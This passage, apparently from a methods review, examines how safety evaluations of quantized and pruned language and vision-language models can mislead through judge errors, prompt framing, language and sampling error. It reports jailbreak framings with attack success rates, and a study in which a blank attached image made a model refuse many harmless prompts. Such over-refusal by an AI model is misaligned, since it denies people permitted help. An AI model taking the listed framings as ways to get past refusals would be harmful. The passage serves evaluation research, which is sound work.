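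The results look much better in Wang and colleagues' check of GPT-5 on MMJailBench. GPT-5's agreement with human experts on the five-point harm scale was 0.97, measured by a weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily. The attack success rate (ASR) based on GPT-5's scores differed from the experts' by only 0.3 points. But the paper doesn't include the number of responses the experts labelled or how well they agreed with each other. With quadratic weights, confusing a 3 with a 4 counts only a sixteenth as much as confusing a 1 with a 5, even though that is where the benchmark separates failed attacks from successful ones.

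GPT-5 also had to identify responses in which the model had misunderstood the task. It was right in 96.3% of cases, but accuracy is a weak measure here because such misunderstandings are rare. They made up only 2.26% of the full benchmark, so a judge that never reported one would be right 97.7% of the time there. Macro-F1 is more informative because it gives the rare and the common category equal weight. GPT-5 scored 0.85, compared with about 0.49 for a judge that never reported a misunderstanding, so GPT-5 can find these cases, though not perfectly.

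To make testing cheaper, Wang and colleagues trained a smaller judge on GPT-5's labels. It agreed closely with GPT-5 (weighted kappa of 0.95), but this only shows that it reproduces GPT-5's labels, including any mistakes. The paper describes the small judge as multimodal in one place, but names its base model as Qwen3-8B, which takes only text. If the base model is named correctly, the small judge can't process the images either.

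Neither of these checks covers compressed variants, but the text-only study by Kharinaev and colleagues does. Five linguists labelled 1,067 responses from each of four versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model. Their agreement was 0.623 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge, Gemma 2 27B, matched the human labels on 92% of responses. The remaining 8% is about 85 responses per version, whereas by the same judge's labels, quantizing this model with AWQ reduced the number of safe responses by only 38.

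The researchers also gave Gemma a multiple-choice safety test. It scored 82.4% overall but only 61.9% on questions about unfairness and bias, so its labels on that subject may be less reliable than the average agreement suggests.

### How judge errors change a rate

Sensitivity and specificity determine how a true harmful-response rate turns into the one that a study reports:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

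The first product is the share of responses that are harmful and flagged, and the second is the share that are harmless but flagged anyway. For Tan and colleagues' harmless prompts, the true rate of harmful responses was 3.1%, and the majority vote had a sensitivity of 0.578 and a specificity of 0.766. The formula gives 0.031 × 0.578 + 0.969 × 0.234 = 24.5%, which matches the 352 flagged responses out of 1,435. When harmful responses are rare, even a moderate false-alarm rate can produce most of the observed rate.

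If sensitivity and specificity are the same for the baseline and the compressed variant, subtracting one observed rate from the other leaves

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The factor in brackets is at most 1. A judge with the same error rates on both models can therefore make a real difference look smaller, but it can't create one where none exists or reverse its direction unless it is worse than random guessing. With the majority vote's error rates on harmful prompts, the factor is 0.817 + 0.900 − 1 = 0.717, so a true difference of 10 points would appear as about 7.

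Unequal errors are more dangerous. Suppose the baseline and its compressed variant both respond harmfully to 40% of requests, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.9 on the baseline's responses but only 0.8 on the variant's:

- **Baseline:** 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%
- **Compressed variant:** 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 48%

The study would report that compression had made the model six points less safe, even though only the judge's error rate had changed.

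### Qwen3-4B under two judges

Agnihotri and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a text-only model from 2025, on SORRY-Bench in two experiments with different judges. In the first, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a prompted language model, decided whether each response fulfilled the unsafe request. The second used both a version of Mistral 7B that SORRY-Bench's developers had trained for this task and a search for refusal phrases. The uncompressed model is in BF16, a 16-bit format.

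| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Trained Mistral judge | Refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 300 | 426 | 426 |
| Unsafe fulfilment, BF16 | 14.67% | 35.92% | 38.26% |
| Unsafe fulfilment, INT4 | 19.00% | 44.13% | 46.24% |
| Difference in points | 4.3 | 8.2 | 8.0 |

All three columns show more unsafe fulfilment after quantization. But the baseline's rate differs by 21 points between the first two, far more than quantization changed the rate in either. Comparing the BF16 result from the first experiment with the INT4 result from the second would wrongly suggest that quantization had tripled the rate.

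The researchers attribute the different values to the judges. The judges probably explain part of the difference, but the samples also differed, and the prompting may have too. In the DeepSeek experiment, each request followed five worked examples, which the researchers chose because they made the responses more coherent. The researchers don't mention such examples for the second experiment. Without them, Qwen3-4B may have produced different responses, including more broken ones. Only running both judges on the same responses would show how much of the gap comes from the judges.

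The size of the quantization effect is just as uncertain. The Mistral judge measured a difference of 8.2 points and the DeepSeek judge 4.3. If the two experiments were equivalent and each judge had the same error rates on both versions, the true difference would be at least 8.2 points, because such errors can only shrink the measured difference. DeepSeek's factor (sensitivity + specificity − 1) would then be at most 4.3 / 8.2, or about 0.53, which would make it a rather poor judge. But the Mistral judge could equally have exaggerated the difference by making more false alarms on the INT4 version. The published results include no human labels for either version, so they can't show which explanation is right.

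The Mistral judge and the phrase search give rates about two points apart on both versions, but they may not be flagging the same responses. Two judges that each flag 150 of 426 responses might agree on all 150 or on far fewer.

The DeepSeek judge also rated the other two quantized versions as safer than the baseline, with unsafe fulfilment rates of 13.33% for INT8 and 11.00% for AWQ. The researchers didn't run the Mistral judge on these versions, so we don't know whether it would also rate them as safer.

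### Why compression can make the errors unequal

A judge doesn't need to treat the two models differently for its errors to become unequal. A change in the mix of responses is enough. Suppose the judge recognises every clear refusal as harmless but wrongly flags 40% of vague, harmless answers. In the example above, each model gives 60 harmless responses to 100 requests:

| | Clear refusals | Vague answers | False alarms | Specificity |
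|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45 | 15 | 6 | 0.9 |
| Compressed variant | 30 | 30 | 12 | 0.8 |

If compression replaces some clear refusals with vague answers, specificity falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and the false six-point difference appears. Tan and colleagues' results show that such shifts can be large, since the same majority vote had a specificity of 0.90 on responses to harmful prompts and 0.77 on responses to harmless ones.

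Compression can change the mix of outputs in several ways. It can make some incoherent, and the judge of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B sometimes counted incoherent output as fulfilling unsafe requests. It can also change the wording of refusals, which matters most for phrase searches. In a VLM, losing image tokens may lead to more answers about the wrong object, which a judge without the image can't identify as mistakes.

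Judge errors can also make a compressed variant look safer than it is. If the variant gives less detailed harmful help, a judge may miss more of it.

The linguists' labels from the study by Kharinaev and colleagues show unequal errors in practice. The table compares these labels with Gemma's, counting every response that Gemma didn't label safe as "not safe".

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B (text-only) | Safe, linguists | Safe, Gemma | Unsafe, linguists | Not safe, Gemma |
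|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90.59% | 93.06% | 7.36% | 6.94% |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 90.75% | 93.25% | 7.77% | 6.75% |
| QuIP#, 2 bits | 78.81% | 84.25% | 13.45% | 15.75% |

Gemma overestimated the share of safe responses by about 2.5 points for both the baseline and the QUIK version, so the error cancels out when the two are compared. For the two-bit QuIP# version, the overestimate was 5.4 points, so the measured loss of safe responses was 8.8 points instead of 11.8.

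Gemma's single rate therefore understated the loss by about a quarter. If the rest of its labels all mean "unsafe", it also overstated the increase in unsafe outputs, at 8.8 points against the linguists' 6.1. The likely reason is that the QuIP# version produced gibberish and repetition, which the linguists labelled separately. Gemma seems to have labelled some of it safe and some of it not. The overall agreement of 92% does not reveal either error.

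### A different judge for each benchmark

In their ICML 2026 study of token pruning, Wang and colleagues judged responses with GPT-4o mini on MM-SafetyBench, a phrase search followed by GPT-4o mini on FigStep, and Llama Guard on JailBreakV-28K. They used the same judge for the baseline and the pruned variants on each benchmark, so those comparisons are fair if the judge's error rates were the same for both. The average over the three benchmarks is harder to interpret because it combines three definitions of a successful attack. The size of the effect also can't be compared directly across benchmarks. With FasterVLM, for example, the attack success rate rose by 12.7 points on MM-SafetyBench but only 3.6 on JailBreakV-28K. A less accurate judge on JailBreakV-28K would make the increase there look smaller, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. If the true increases were equal and GPT-4o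 mini made no errors, Llama Guard's sensitivity and specificity would have to add up to only about 1.28, for instance 0.64 each.

Wang and colleagues write that these benchmarks provide assessments in line with human judgment, but they report no human labels of their own. Repeated runs of the repaired TRIM variant gave nearly the same ASR, with standard deviations of at most 0.7 points, and they name the randomness of GPT-4o mini as one source of the variation. This repeatability is useful, but it doesn't show that the judge is accurate, because a judge can make the same mistakes in every run.

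TRIM raised the ASR on MM-SafetyBench by 6.5 points. If 45% of the responses were truly harmless and nothing else had changed, unequal judge errors could explain the whole increase only if the judge's specificity were 6.5 / 0.45, or about 14 points, lower on the pruned variant. A difference that large is possible for a badly damaged model but less likely for one that kept nearly all its utility. Human labels for a sample of responses from each variant would have shown whether unequal errors explain the increase.

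### Correcting the rates with human labels

If researchers know a judge's sensitivity and specificity for a particular variant, they can solve the error formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the baseline in the example, this gives (0.42 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.8 = 40%. For the compressed variant, it gives (0.48 + 0.8 − 1) / 0.7 = 40%, so the six-point difference disappears.

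The correction works only if the judge's error rates are estimated separately for each variant. Suppose the researchers label a mixed sample from both models, find an average specificity of 0.85 and use it for both. The corrected rates are then 36% and 44%, so the false difference grows from six points to eight. Using error rates from a published validation study can have the same effect, especially if that study tested only uncompressed models.

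There is a simpler way to use the human labels. For each variant, people check a random sample of the responses that the judge labelled harmful and another of those it labelled harmless. The true rate is then

true rate = observed rate × share of flagged responses that are harmful + (1 − observed rate) × share of unflagged responses that are harmful.

In the example, 36 of the baseline's 42 flagged responses are harmful (85.7%), as are 4 of its 58 unflagged ones (6.9%), so its overall harmful rate is 0.42 × 0.857 + 0.58 × 0.069 = 40%. For the compressed variant, 36 of 48 flagged responses are harmful (75%), as are 4 of 52 unflagged ones (7.7%), so its overall rate is also 40%. The harmful share of flagged responses drops from 85.7% to 75% because the judge raises more false alarms on the variant.

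If researchers estimate the variant's specificity from only 100 harmless responses, the estimate could easily be off by 0.04. With a specificity of 0.76 instead of 0.80, the corrected rate would be 36%, and with 0.84 it would be 43%. A small sample is therefore enough to detect a serious problem with the judge, but not to confirm that two variants are equally safe to within a few points.

Annotators shouldn't know which variant wrote a response or how the judge labelled it, since either could influence them. Kharinaev and colleagues randomised the order of the models for each linguist. Annotators labelling a VLM's responses should also see the image. Tan and colleagues' instructions to annotators mention only the goal and the response, so their human labels may share some of the judges' errors.

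Human labels contain errors too, and some responses are ambiguous. Researchers can test whether the ambiguity matters by counting the ambiguous responses first as harmless and then as harmful. In the linguists' labels, this barely changes the increase in unsafe responses for the two-bit QuIP# version, which is 6.1 points with the ambiguous responses left out and 6.2 with them included. Also counting gibberish as unsafe would raise the increase to 11.8 points.

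## How the choice of prompts changes the comparison

A compressed variant can refuse less often than its baseline model on one benchmark and more often on another. Gu and colleagues found this with FastV, a pruning method that keeps the image tokens the last text token attends to most. When they applied it to Qwen2.5-VL, the refusal rate fell from 19.00% to 0.00% on SafeBench, but rose from 8.49% to 29.81% on HADES and from 33.65% to 38.24% on MM-SafetyBench. The average over the three benchmarks rose only from 20.38% to 22.68%, so someone who saw only the average would think FastV had made little difference.

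Whether FastV raises or lowers the overall refusal rate therefore depends on the mix of items. In a test made up only of SafeBench and HADES items, it would lower the rate if more than about 53% of the items came from SafeBench, and raise it otherwise.

Other pruning methods show the same pattern. The table gives the change in the refusal rate, in percentage points, for the four methods that Gu and colleagues compared with their own:

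| Model | Method | SafeBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | FastV | −19.0 | +21.3 | +4.6 |
| | PDrop | −14.5 | +11.7 | +5.0 |
| | VTW | −13.8 | +17.9 | +0.2 |
| | Average pooling | −2.8 | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | FastV | +2.0 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| | PDrop | −16.4 | +2.3 | +3.0 |
| | VTW | −9.0 | +7.5 | +11.0 |
| | Average pooling | +5.0 | +6.1 | +6.4 |

In five of the eight rows, refusals fell on SafeBench and rose on HADES. This reversal depends on the model as well as the method, since FastV didn't show it on LLaVA-OneVision.

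These rates come from a search for refusal phrases, but the reversal for FastV on Qwen also appears in the labels from the other judge, GPT-5 mini. By those labels, the share of responses that declined or redirected the request fell from 20.3% to 3.5% on SafeBench and rose from 60.8% to 72.6% on HADES. The labels don't confirm the HADES gains for VTW, which discards all image tokens after a certain layer. With VTW on Qwen, the refusal rate rose 17.9 points by the phrase search but fell 15.4 points by GPT-5 mini's labels. The two measures also disagree about VTW on LLaVA-OneVision, so only three of the five reversals appear in both.

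### Possible causes of the reversal

A SafeBench image contains only text, so the model has to read it to know what the user wants. HADES images also include a generated picture of the subject and an adversarial image meant to provoke compliance, which give the model more information than text alone.

Reading scores don't strongly support the obvious explanation, which is that the model refuses fewer requests under FastV because FastV makes the text illegible. The table compares Qwen's score on OCRBench, a general reading test, with its refusal rate on SafeBench. OOD-VTP is the method Gu and colleagues designed for safety, and DART is another pruning method.

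| Version of Qwen2.5-VL | OCRBench, out of 1,000 | Refusals, SafeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline model | 861 | 19.0% |
| FastV | 799 | 0.0% |
| OOD-VTP | 753 | 31.5% |
| DART | 573 | 11.0% |

FastV left Qwen with the best reading score of the three pruned variants but the fewest refusals. It could still have made the text in the SafeBench images harder for Qwen to read. Asking each variant to copy out that text would show whether it did, but Gu and colleagues don't report such a test.

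Moving FastV's pruning from its usual early layer to layers 13 to 17 brought the refusal rate on SafeBench to 29.5%, compared with 19.0% for the baseline. On the validation items, OOD-VTP worked best in layers 13 to 17 for SafeBench, 1 to 12 for HADES and 9 to 12 for MM-SafetyBench. An early layer is therefore inside the best range for HADES and outside it for SafeBench, which fits the finding that early pruning helped on HADES and hurt on SafeBench. But the paper doesn't report moving FastV's pruning layer on HADES, so only the SafeBench half of this explanation has direct support. The layer results also don't explain why early pruning should help with one kind of image and hurt with another.

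The HADES result is more likely due to its adversarial images than to where the harmful words appear. If FastV discards part of an adversarial image, the pattern may stop working, and the model may refuse as it would have without the pattern. Running HADES again without the adversarial images would test this. Pruning leaves typed text untouched, so it may do less damage when the harm is in that text, but this doesn't fit HADES, which moves the harmful words out of the text and into the image.

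Adversarial inputs tuned on the uncompressed model can make a compressed one look more robust than it is, as *On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* warns. Gu and colleagues' own attacks on OOD-VTP illustrate this. Their attacks with no limit on changes to the image succeeded on 14% of requests when tuned without the pruning rule and 32% when tuned with it.

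### The mix of items in VLMSafe-420

A single benchmark can hide differences between kinds of items in the same way as an average over several. The change in its overall rate is

overall change = sum over all kinds of (share of items × change for that kind).

In VLMSafe-420, Elluru and colleagues attribute the baseline's low refusal rate of 39.0% to the 150 items that pair a harmful image with a neutral prompt. If the baseline refused none of these, it refused 164 of the other 270 items, or about 61%.

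The published results don't report each kind of item separately, so this is the highest possible rate for the 270, not a measured one. If the compressed variants also refused none of the 150 neutral prompts, including those prompts makes every drop in refusals look smaller. Pruning half the weights with Wanda would have lowered the refusal rate on the other 270 items by about 27 points, compared with 17 points on the full set. For NF4 quantization, the drop would be 8 points instead of 5.

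The 44 typographic items have even less influence, because they make up about a tenth of the benchmark. If a variant's refusal rate on them fell by 19 points, as Qwen's did with FastV on SafeBench, the overall rate would fall by only 2 points. Researchers would probably overlook a change that small. Reporting results separately for the three kinds of items would prevent this, although 44 items are too few to measure a modest change.

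### The wording of a request

Wording can affect results far more than compression does in most of the VLM studies. MMJailBench gave 16 uncompressed models the same harmful intents in six framings. The gap between the most and least effective framing ranged from 8.8 points for GPT-5 to 90.8 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a median of about 58. By comparison, removing half the weights with Wanda raised the attack success rate (ASR) of six VLMs by 2.8 to 15.5 points.

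| Framing | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic analysis | 91.4% | 25.4% | 0.7% |
| System role | 0.7% | 22.3% | 0.0% |
| Story | 88.6% | 14.2% | 0.4% |
| Code | 64.2% | 15.4% | 0.9% |
| Structure to complete | 84.7% | 29.1% | 8.8% |
| Supposed safety purpose | 35.6% | 13.5% | 1.9% |

Qwen2.5-VL looks much safer than the newer Qwen3-VL with the system-role framing, but much less safe with any of the other five framings. A benchmark that used only one framing could therefore rank either model as safer.

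The same could happen with a baseline model and its compressed variant, even when both receive identical prompts. If researchers tested a quantized Qwen2.5-VL with only the system-role framing, the ASR could fall by at most 0.7 points, because the baseline complied with only 0.7% of those requests. With the academic framing, the ASR can't rise by more than 8.6 points, however much damage quantization does. The code and safety-purpose framings leave room for a change in either direction.

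Smaller differences in wording may matter too. When Liu and colleagues built MM-SafetyBench in 2023, they noticed that commands led to more unsafe responses than polite requests, with and without images. They included both kinds of prompt in the benchmark but did not report separate rates for them.

### Safety prompts

Many developers put standing instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. Researchers can add a safety prompt, which tells the model to refuse harmful requests, either there or at the start of the user's message. In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested a safety prompt that cut the ASR of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 77% to 16% but had less effect on the other models. They attribute the smaller effect to those models' weaker ability to follow instructions.

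*Video-SafetyBench* (2025) reports the same kind of test on three larger VLMs, of which Qwen2.5-VL dates from 2025 and the other two from 2024. The figures are ASRs:

| Model | FigStep, no safety prompt | FigStep, safety prompt | MM-SafetyBench, no safety prompt | MM-SafetyBench, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.8% | 25.0% | 66.9% | 51.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 87.4% | 39.4% | 67.3% | 54.1% |
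| InternVL2.5-78B | 33.6% | 10.2% | 63.2% | 44.4% |

The safety prompt reduced the gap between LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen on FigStep from 46.6 points to 14.4. On MM-SafetyBench, the two models were close together with or without the prompt. The prompt had even less effect on the study's own benchmark, which pairs harmless text with harmful videos, where it lowered the ASR by an average of only 13% of its original value.

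None of these models was a compressed variant, but Gu and colleagues combined pruning with AdaShield, a protective prompt, on SafeBench. Their results show how much the effect of pruning depended on that prompt:

| Refusal rate, Qwen2.5-VL | No pruning | OOD-VTP | Effect of pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 19.0% | 31.5% | +12.5 points |
| AdaShield | 72.0% | 93.8% | +21.8 points |

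Pruning added 9.3 points more with AdaShield than without it. Pruning did better in both tests, but a safety prompt could also put a compressed model at a disadvantage. If quantization makes a model worse at following instructions, the quantized model might refuse as often as its baseline when neither receives a safety prompt, but less often when both do. A developer who plans to use a system prompt should therefore include it in the comparison.

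### Templates, attached images, worked examples and decoding

In Kadadekar's text-only study, a mismatch in chat templates could explain part of the apparent loss of refusals. The same risk exists for VLMs, where the software also has to put the image tokens in the right place. If researchers run a baseline in one program and its quantized variant in another, they should check that both models receive the same tokens.

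Even the presence of an image can change how often a model refuses. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026) compares responses to harmless prompts with and without a blank picture attached, using 100 prompts of each kind. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the refusal rate changed as follows:

| Harmless prompts | No image | Blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 2% | 2% |
| Prompts on the same topics as harmful ones | 3% | 36% |
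| Prompts that seem toxic but aren't | 12% | 63% |

The picture contained nothing that could make a request more dangerous, so the extra refusals are over-refusal. A text-only test would have missed nearly all of them. In MMJailBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 likewise complied with harmful requests relatively often when they came without an image. Most of the other models didn't behave this way, and on average a blank image raised the ASR slightly.

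If image tokens trigger some refusals regardless of what the image shows, visual token pruning could lower the refusal rate by discarding most of those tokens, even when the image is irrelevant to the request. Researchers could test this by attaching blank images to harmless and harmful requests and comparing refusal rates with and without pruning.

Worked examples in the prompt can also affect the comparison, because a model tends to imitate their format and tone. There is little evidence about this effect. In the text-only audit by Agnihotri and colleagues, the examples made the responses more coherent. This could reduce the broken output of a badly damaged variant while barely changing the baseline's output. But the audit's experiments on Qwen3-4B don't isolate the effect of the examples on the harmful-response rate.

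The best evidence on decoding settings, which control how a model picks each token, again comes from text-only models. When Chen and colleagues tested Llama 2, the measured effect of AWQ was 17.3 points with a top-p of 0.7 and 4.5 points at a temperature of 0.7. Gu and colleagues ran all their tests with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. This makes their results repeatable, but users who sample at a higher temperature may see different refusal rates.

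### The language of a request

Most of the benchmarks in the compression studies are in English. Two VLM studies from 2026 suggest that English results may not carry over to other languages, although their findings differ in direction. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) averages the ASR of 11 open VLMs for each language and finds that the models are more vulnerable in several languages than English-centred tests suggest. It attributes this to the dominance of English in both general training and safety training.

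*Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) uses a translated version of MM-SafetyBench. With text alone, the ASR was typically higher in languages with plenty of training data and lower in several languages with little. Refusals didn't rise as the ASR fell, so the models probably didn't understand the requests. Typographic images were far less effective in non-Latin scripts.

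Both results are plausible. A model with a weak grasp of a language may miss the harm in a request and comply, or it may fail to understand the request at all. A compressed variant that has lost some ability in that language could therefore have a higher or lower ASR than its baseline. Explaining the difference would require both the refusal rate and a check for misunderstood requests.

The language of the prompts can also reverse which model ranks as safer. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a text-only study, the attack success rate in Albanian was 25.8% for Olmo-32B and 4.0% for Llama-70B, but in Amharic it was 7.8% for Olmo and 9.6% for Llama. Testing only in English would also have missed most of the damage from quantization that Al Hakim and colleagues found in text-only models. The largest loss of safe responses was 16.5 points in Arabic and 4.6 in English.

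### Requests near the boundary

Small changes to a prompt and small changes to the weights can have the same effect, because both alter the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens. The first few words often decide whether a response becomes a refusal. Let the margin m be the score for an opening such as "Sorry" minus the score for an opening such as "Sure". If the model had only these two choices and sampled at a temperature of 1, the probability of a refusal would be

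p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

At a margin of 0, the model refuses half the time. If a new wording or a rounding error raises the margin by 0.4, the probability of refusal rises from 50% to 60%. At a margin of 4, the same change raises it only from 98.2% to 98.8%. A model is therefore most sensitive to these changes on requests it is about equally likely to refuse or comply with.

Greedy decoding makes the change more abrupt. The model refuses whenever the margin is above 0 and complies whenever it is below, so a tiny shift across 0 changes the whole response. If quantization lowers every margin by 0.5, only requests with a baseline margin between 0 and 0.5 flip from refusal to compliance. If 20 of 100 requests are in that range, the refusal rate falls by 20 percentage points.

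Now suppose a safety prompt raises every margin by 3. The requests that flip are then those that had margins between −3 and −2.5 without the safety prompt. If there are only two, the same quantization lowers the refusal rate by 2 points instead of 20. Real models are more complicated, since a response can begin with an apology and then comply, but the example shows how a prompt can change the measured effect of the same compression.

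*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) provides some evidence that such flips are common, though it studies a different kind of refusal, in which a VLM declines to answer because the picture doesn't show enough. Random changes to the model's activations switched about 4% of 900 cases from an answer to a refusal and about 5% the other way, so the overall refusal rate fell by only 0.8 points. Rounding errors aren't random in quite the same way, but they could produce similar flips in both directions.

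Choosing test items by the baseline's responses therefore biases the comparison. If the test had kept only the cases that the unmodified model refused, it would have counted all the lost refusals and none of the new ones, and the random changes would have seemed to make the model refuse less. A compression study that keeps only requests its baseline refuses is biased against the variant in the same way. Keeping only requests that the baseline complies with creates the opposite bias, because the variant can then only gain refusals.

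## Telling a real change from chance

A benchmark is only a sample of the harmful requests people could make. Different requests of the same kind would have produced slightly different rates, and a small gap between a baseline model and its compressed variant might have disappeared or changed direction. In the text-only tests by Agnihotri and colleagues, quantizing Qwen3-4B to INT4 raised its rate of unsafe fulfilment by 8.2 points on 426 requests. On the other 24 requests, which the researchers had used to develop an attack, the rate fell by 4.2 points because the number of unsafe responses dropped from eight to seven.

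### Sampling error

If a model refuses a share p of n independently chosen requests, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n).

The standard error of a measured rate is the typical distance between that rate and the rate over all requests of the same kind. The baseline model in VLMSafe-420 gave genuine refusals to 39.0% of 420 requests, so its standard error is √(0.39 × 0.61 / 420), or 2.4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the measured rate, which gives 34.3% to 43.7% here. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many requests.

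A difference between two rates has a larger error than either rate, because both can be off. If the two samples are independent,

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and z = difference / SE of the difference.

When there is no true difference, z falls outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. Researchers usually call a result outside that range statistically significant. The table applies the formula to three published differences, in percentage points:

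| Comparison | Items | Change | SE | z | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF4, genuine refusals on VLMSafe-420 | 420 | −5.1 | 3.3 | −1.5 | −11.6 to +1.4 |
| TRIM, ASR on MM-SafetyBench | 504 (inferred) | +6.5 | 3.0 | 2.1 | +0.5 to +12.5 |
| HiPrune, ASR on JailBreakV-28K | 280 (inferred) | +1.8 | 4.2 | 0.4 | −6.5 to +10.1 |

By this calculation, the drop in refusals under NF4 could be chance, TRIM's increase is just large enough to be significant, and HiPrune's is well within sampling error. The heavier weight pruning in VLMSafe-420 had a much clearer effect: removing half the weights with Wanda lowered genuine refusals by 17 points, which gives a z of about −5.4.

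Wang and colleagues don't state how many items they used in their study of token pruning. The rates for the pruned variants correspond to whole numbers of successful attacks out of 504 and 280 items (65.87% is 332 of 504, for instance), but the baseline rates don't. With 504 items, 299 successful attacks would be 59.33% and 300 would be 59.52%, while the published rate is 59.37%. The baseline rates may be averages over several runs, or they may come from a different set of items. If the items were different, part of the measured difference could come from them rather than from the pruning.

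### The paired test

The formula above does not account for both models answering the same requests. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and this affects both models alike. Comparing the two responses to each request removes most of that shared variation.

Only discordant items, on which the two models receive different labels, contribute to the difference. Let b be the number of lost refusals, where the baseline refused and the variant didn't, and c the number of new refusals, where only the variant refused. The refusal rate changes by (c − b) / n. If compression had no overall effect, each discordant item would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether the split is too uneven for that:

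z = (b − c) / √(b + c).

With few discordant items, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. For ten lost refusals and two new ones, a split at least that uneven in either direction has a probability of 3.9%.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapted this test to compressed models. They ran versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only model, on 25,282 questions. Storing some of the model's intermediate values in eight bits lowered its accuracy by 0.79 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent samples gives a z of about 1.8, while the paired test gives about 4.2. They calculate that in a typical case, where accuracy is near 50% and only one version is right on a tenth of the questions, ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error of the difference by a factor of about 2.2.

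The published results for NF4 contain b − c but not b + c. The variant gave 22 fewer genuine refusals than the baseline, or 21 if the one response missing from its results was to a request that the baseline refused. How significant that is depends on the unknown number of discordant items:

| Discordant items | Lost refusals | New refusals | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 14 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 61 | 39 | 2.2 |
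| 150 | 86 | 64 | 1.8 |
| 200 | 111 | 89 | 1.6 |

The change is significant at the 5% level only if fewer than about 120 of the 420 items are discordant. Elluru and colleagues don't report how many are. In the text-only tests by Kübler and colleagues, storing the weights in four bits changed the score on 12.6% of all questions and 20.6% of those in a large set with free-text answers. At those rates, NF4 would have about 53 or 86 discordant items, and z would be 3.0 or 2.4. So the loss of refusals under NF4 is probably not due to chance, although refusals may flip more easily than exam answers.

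The missing number matters less for the other two comparisons. TRIM's increase is a net of 33 responses and stays significant unless more than about 280 of the 504 items are discordant, which is more than we would expect from two unrelated models with these rates. HiPrune's increase is a net of five responses. Even if those five were the only discordant items, an exact two-sided test would give a probability of 6.25%, so the increase can't be significant at the 5% level.

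Published rates are occasionally enough to reconstruct the paired results. When FastV lowered Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate on SafeBench from 19% to 0%, every item whose result changed must have been a lost refusal. Even if the test had only 100 items, there would be 19 lost refusals and no gained ones, a split that chance would produce about once in 260,000 tests.

### Why repeated runs don't measure this error

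Wang and colleagues call the improvements from their repair "statistically robust" because five runs of the repaired TRIM variant gave nearly the same ASR. On MM-SafetyBench, the standard deviation was 0.4 points.

The five runs used the same requests, so their spread measures only how much the result varies when the test is repeated on those requests. With 504 items, the standard error from the choice of requests is about 2.2 points, more than five times the spread between runs. Averaging a hundred runs would reduce the run-to-run error almost to zero, but the error from the choice of requests would still be about 2.2 points. The researchers also didn't repeat the runs for the baseline model or for TRIM without the repair.

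Even the standard error can be too small if the items are variations on a few requests. MMJailBench has 16,320 items but only 272 harmful intents, each used 60 times. If the labels for items with the same intent have a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is

16,320 / (1 + 59 × 0.2) = 1,275.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its safety scores, handles this by resampling whole cases. It draws a random set of cases thousands of times, allowing repeats within each set, and recalculates the difference each time. The spread of those differences gives the confidence interval. For MMJailBench, a case would be an intent with all 60 of its items.

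### Equal rates with different answers

Two models can refuse equally often while refusing different requests. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "flips" for answers that change from correct to incorrect, or the reverse, after compression. In its text-only tests, six quantization schemes changed accuracy by 0 to 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

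Gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question has only one way to become right. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the model's two most likely answers. Wrong answers tend to have small margins, so rounding errors change them more often. In Llama 2 70B, for example, one four-bit method changed 5.0% of the correct answers and 13.2% of the incorrect ones. Changes in safety labels can cancel even more easily if the only labels are "refusal" and "not a refusal", because a label that changes can only become the other one.

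*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), a text-only study, examined the effects of quantizing the KV cache, which stores values for earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. Mixtral-8x7B refused 72.7% of 520 harmful requests both before and after four-bit quantization. But after quantization it complied with 10.6% of the requests it had refused before, about 40, so it must have started refusing about 40 others. An evaluation that compared only the two refusal rates would miss these changes.

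There is little evidence on flips in VLMs, and it doesn't concern refusals. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) found that four-bit quantization barely changed accuracy on questions about images and flipped 265 of 9,000 answers (2.9%). It also moved the scores behind the answers towards those the model gives when average image tokens replace the real ones. So a quantized VLM may rely less on the image even when its answer stays the same.

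Flips alone don't show that a model has become worse, because some occur without compression. Kübler and colleagues measured how many there were in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version (text-only) | Answers that flipped | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline model, run again | 1.3% | 0.0 |
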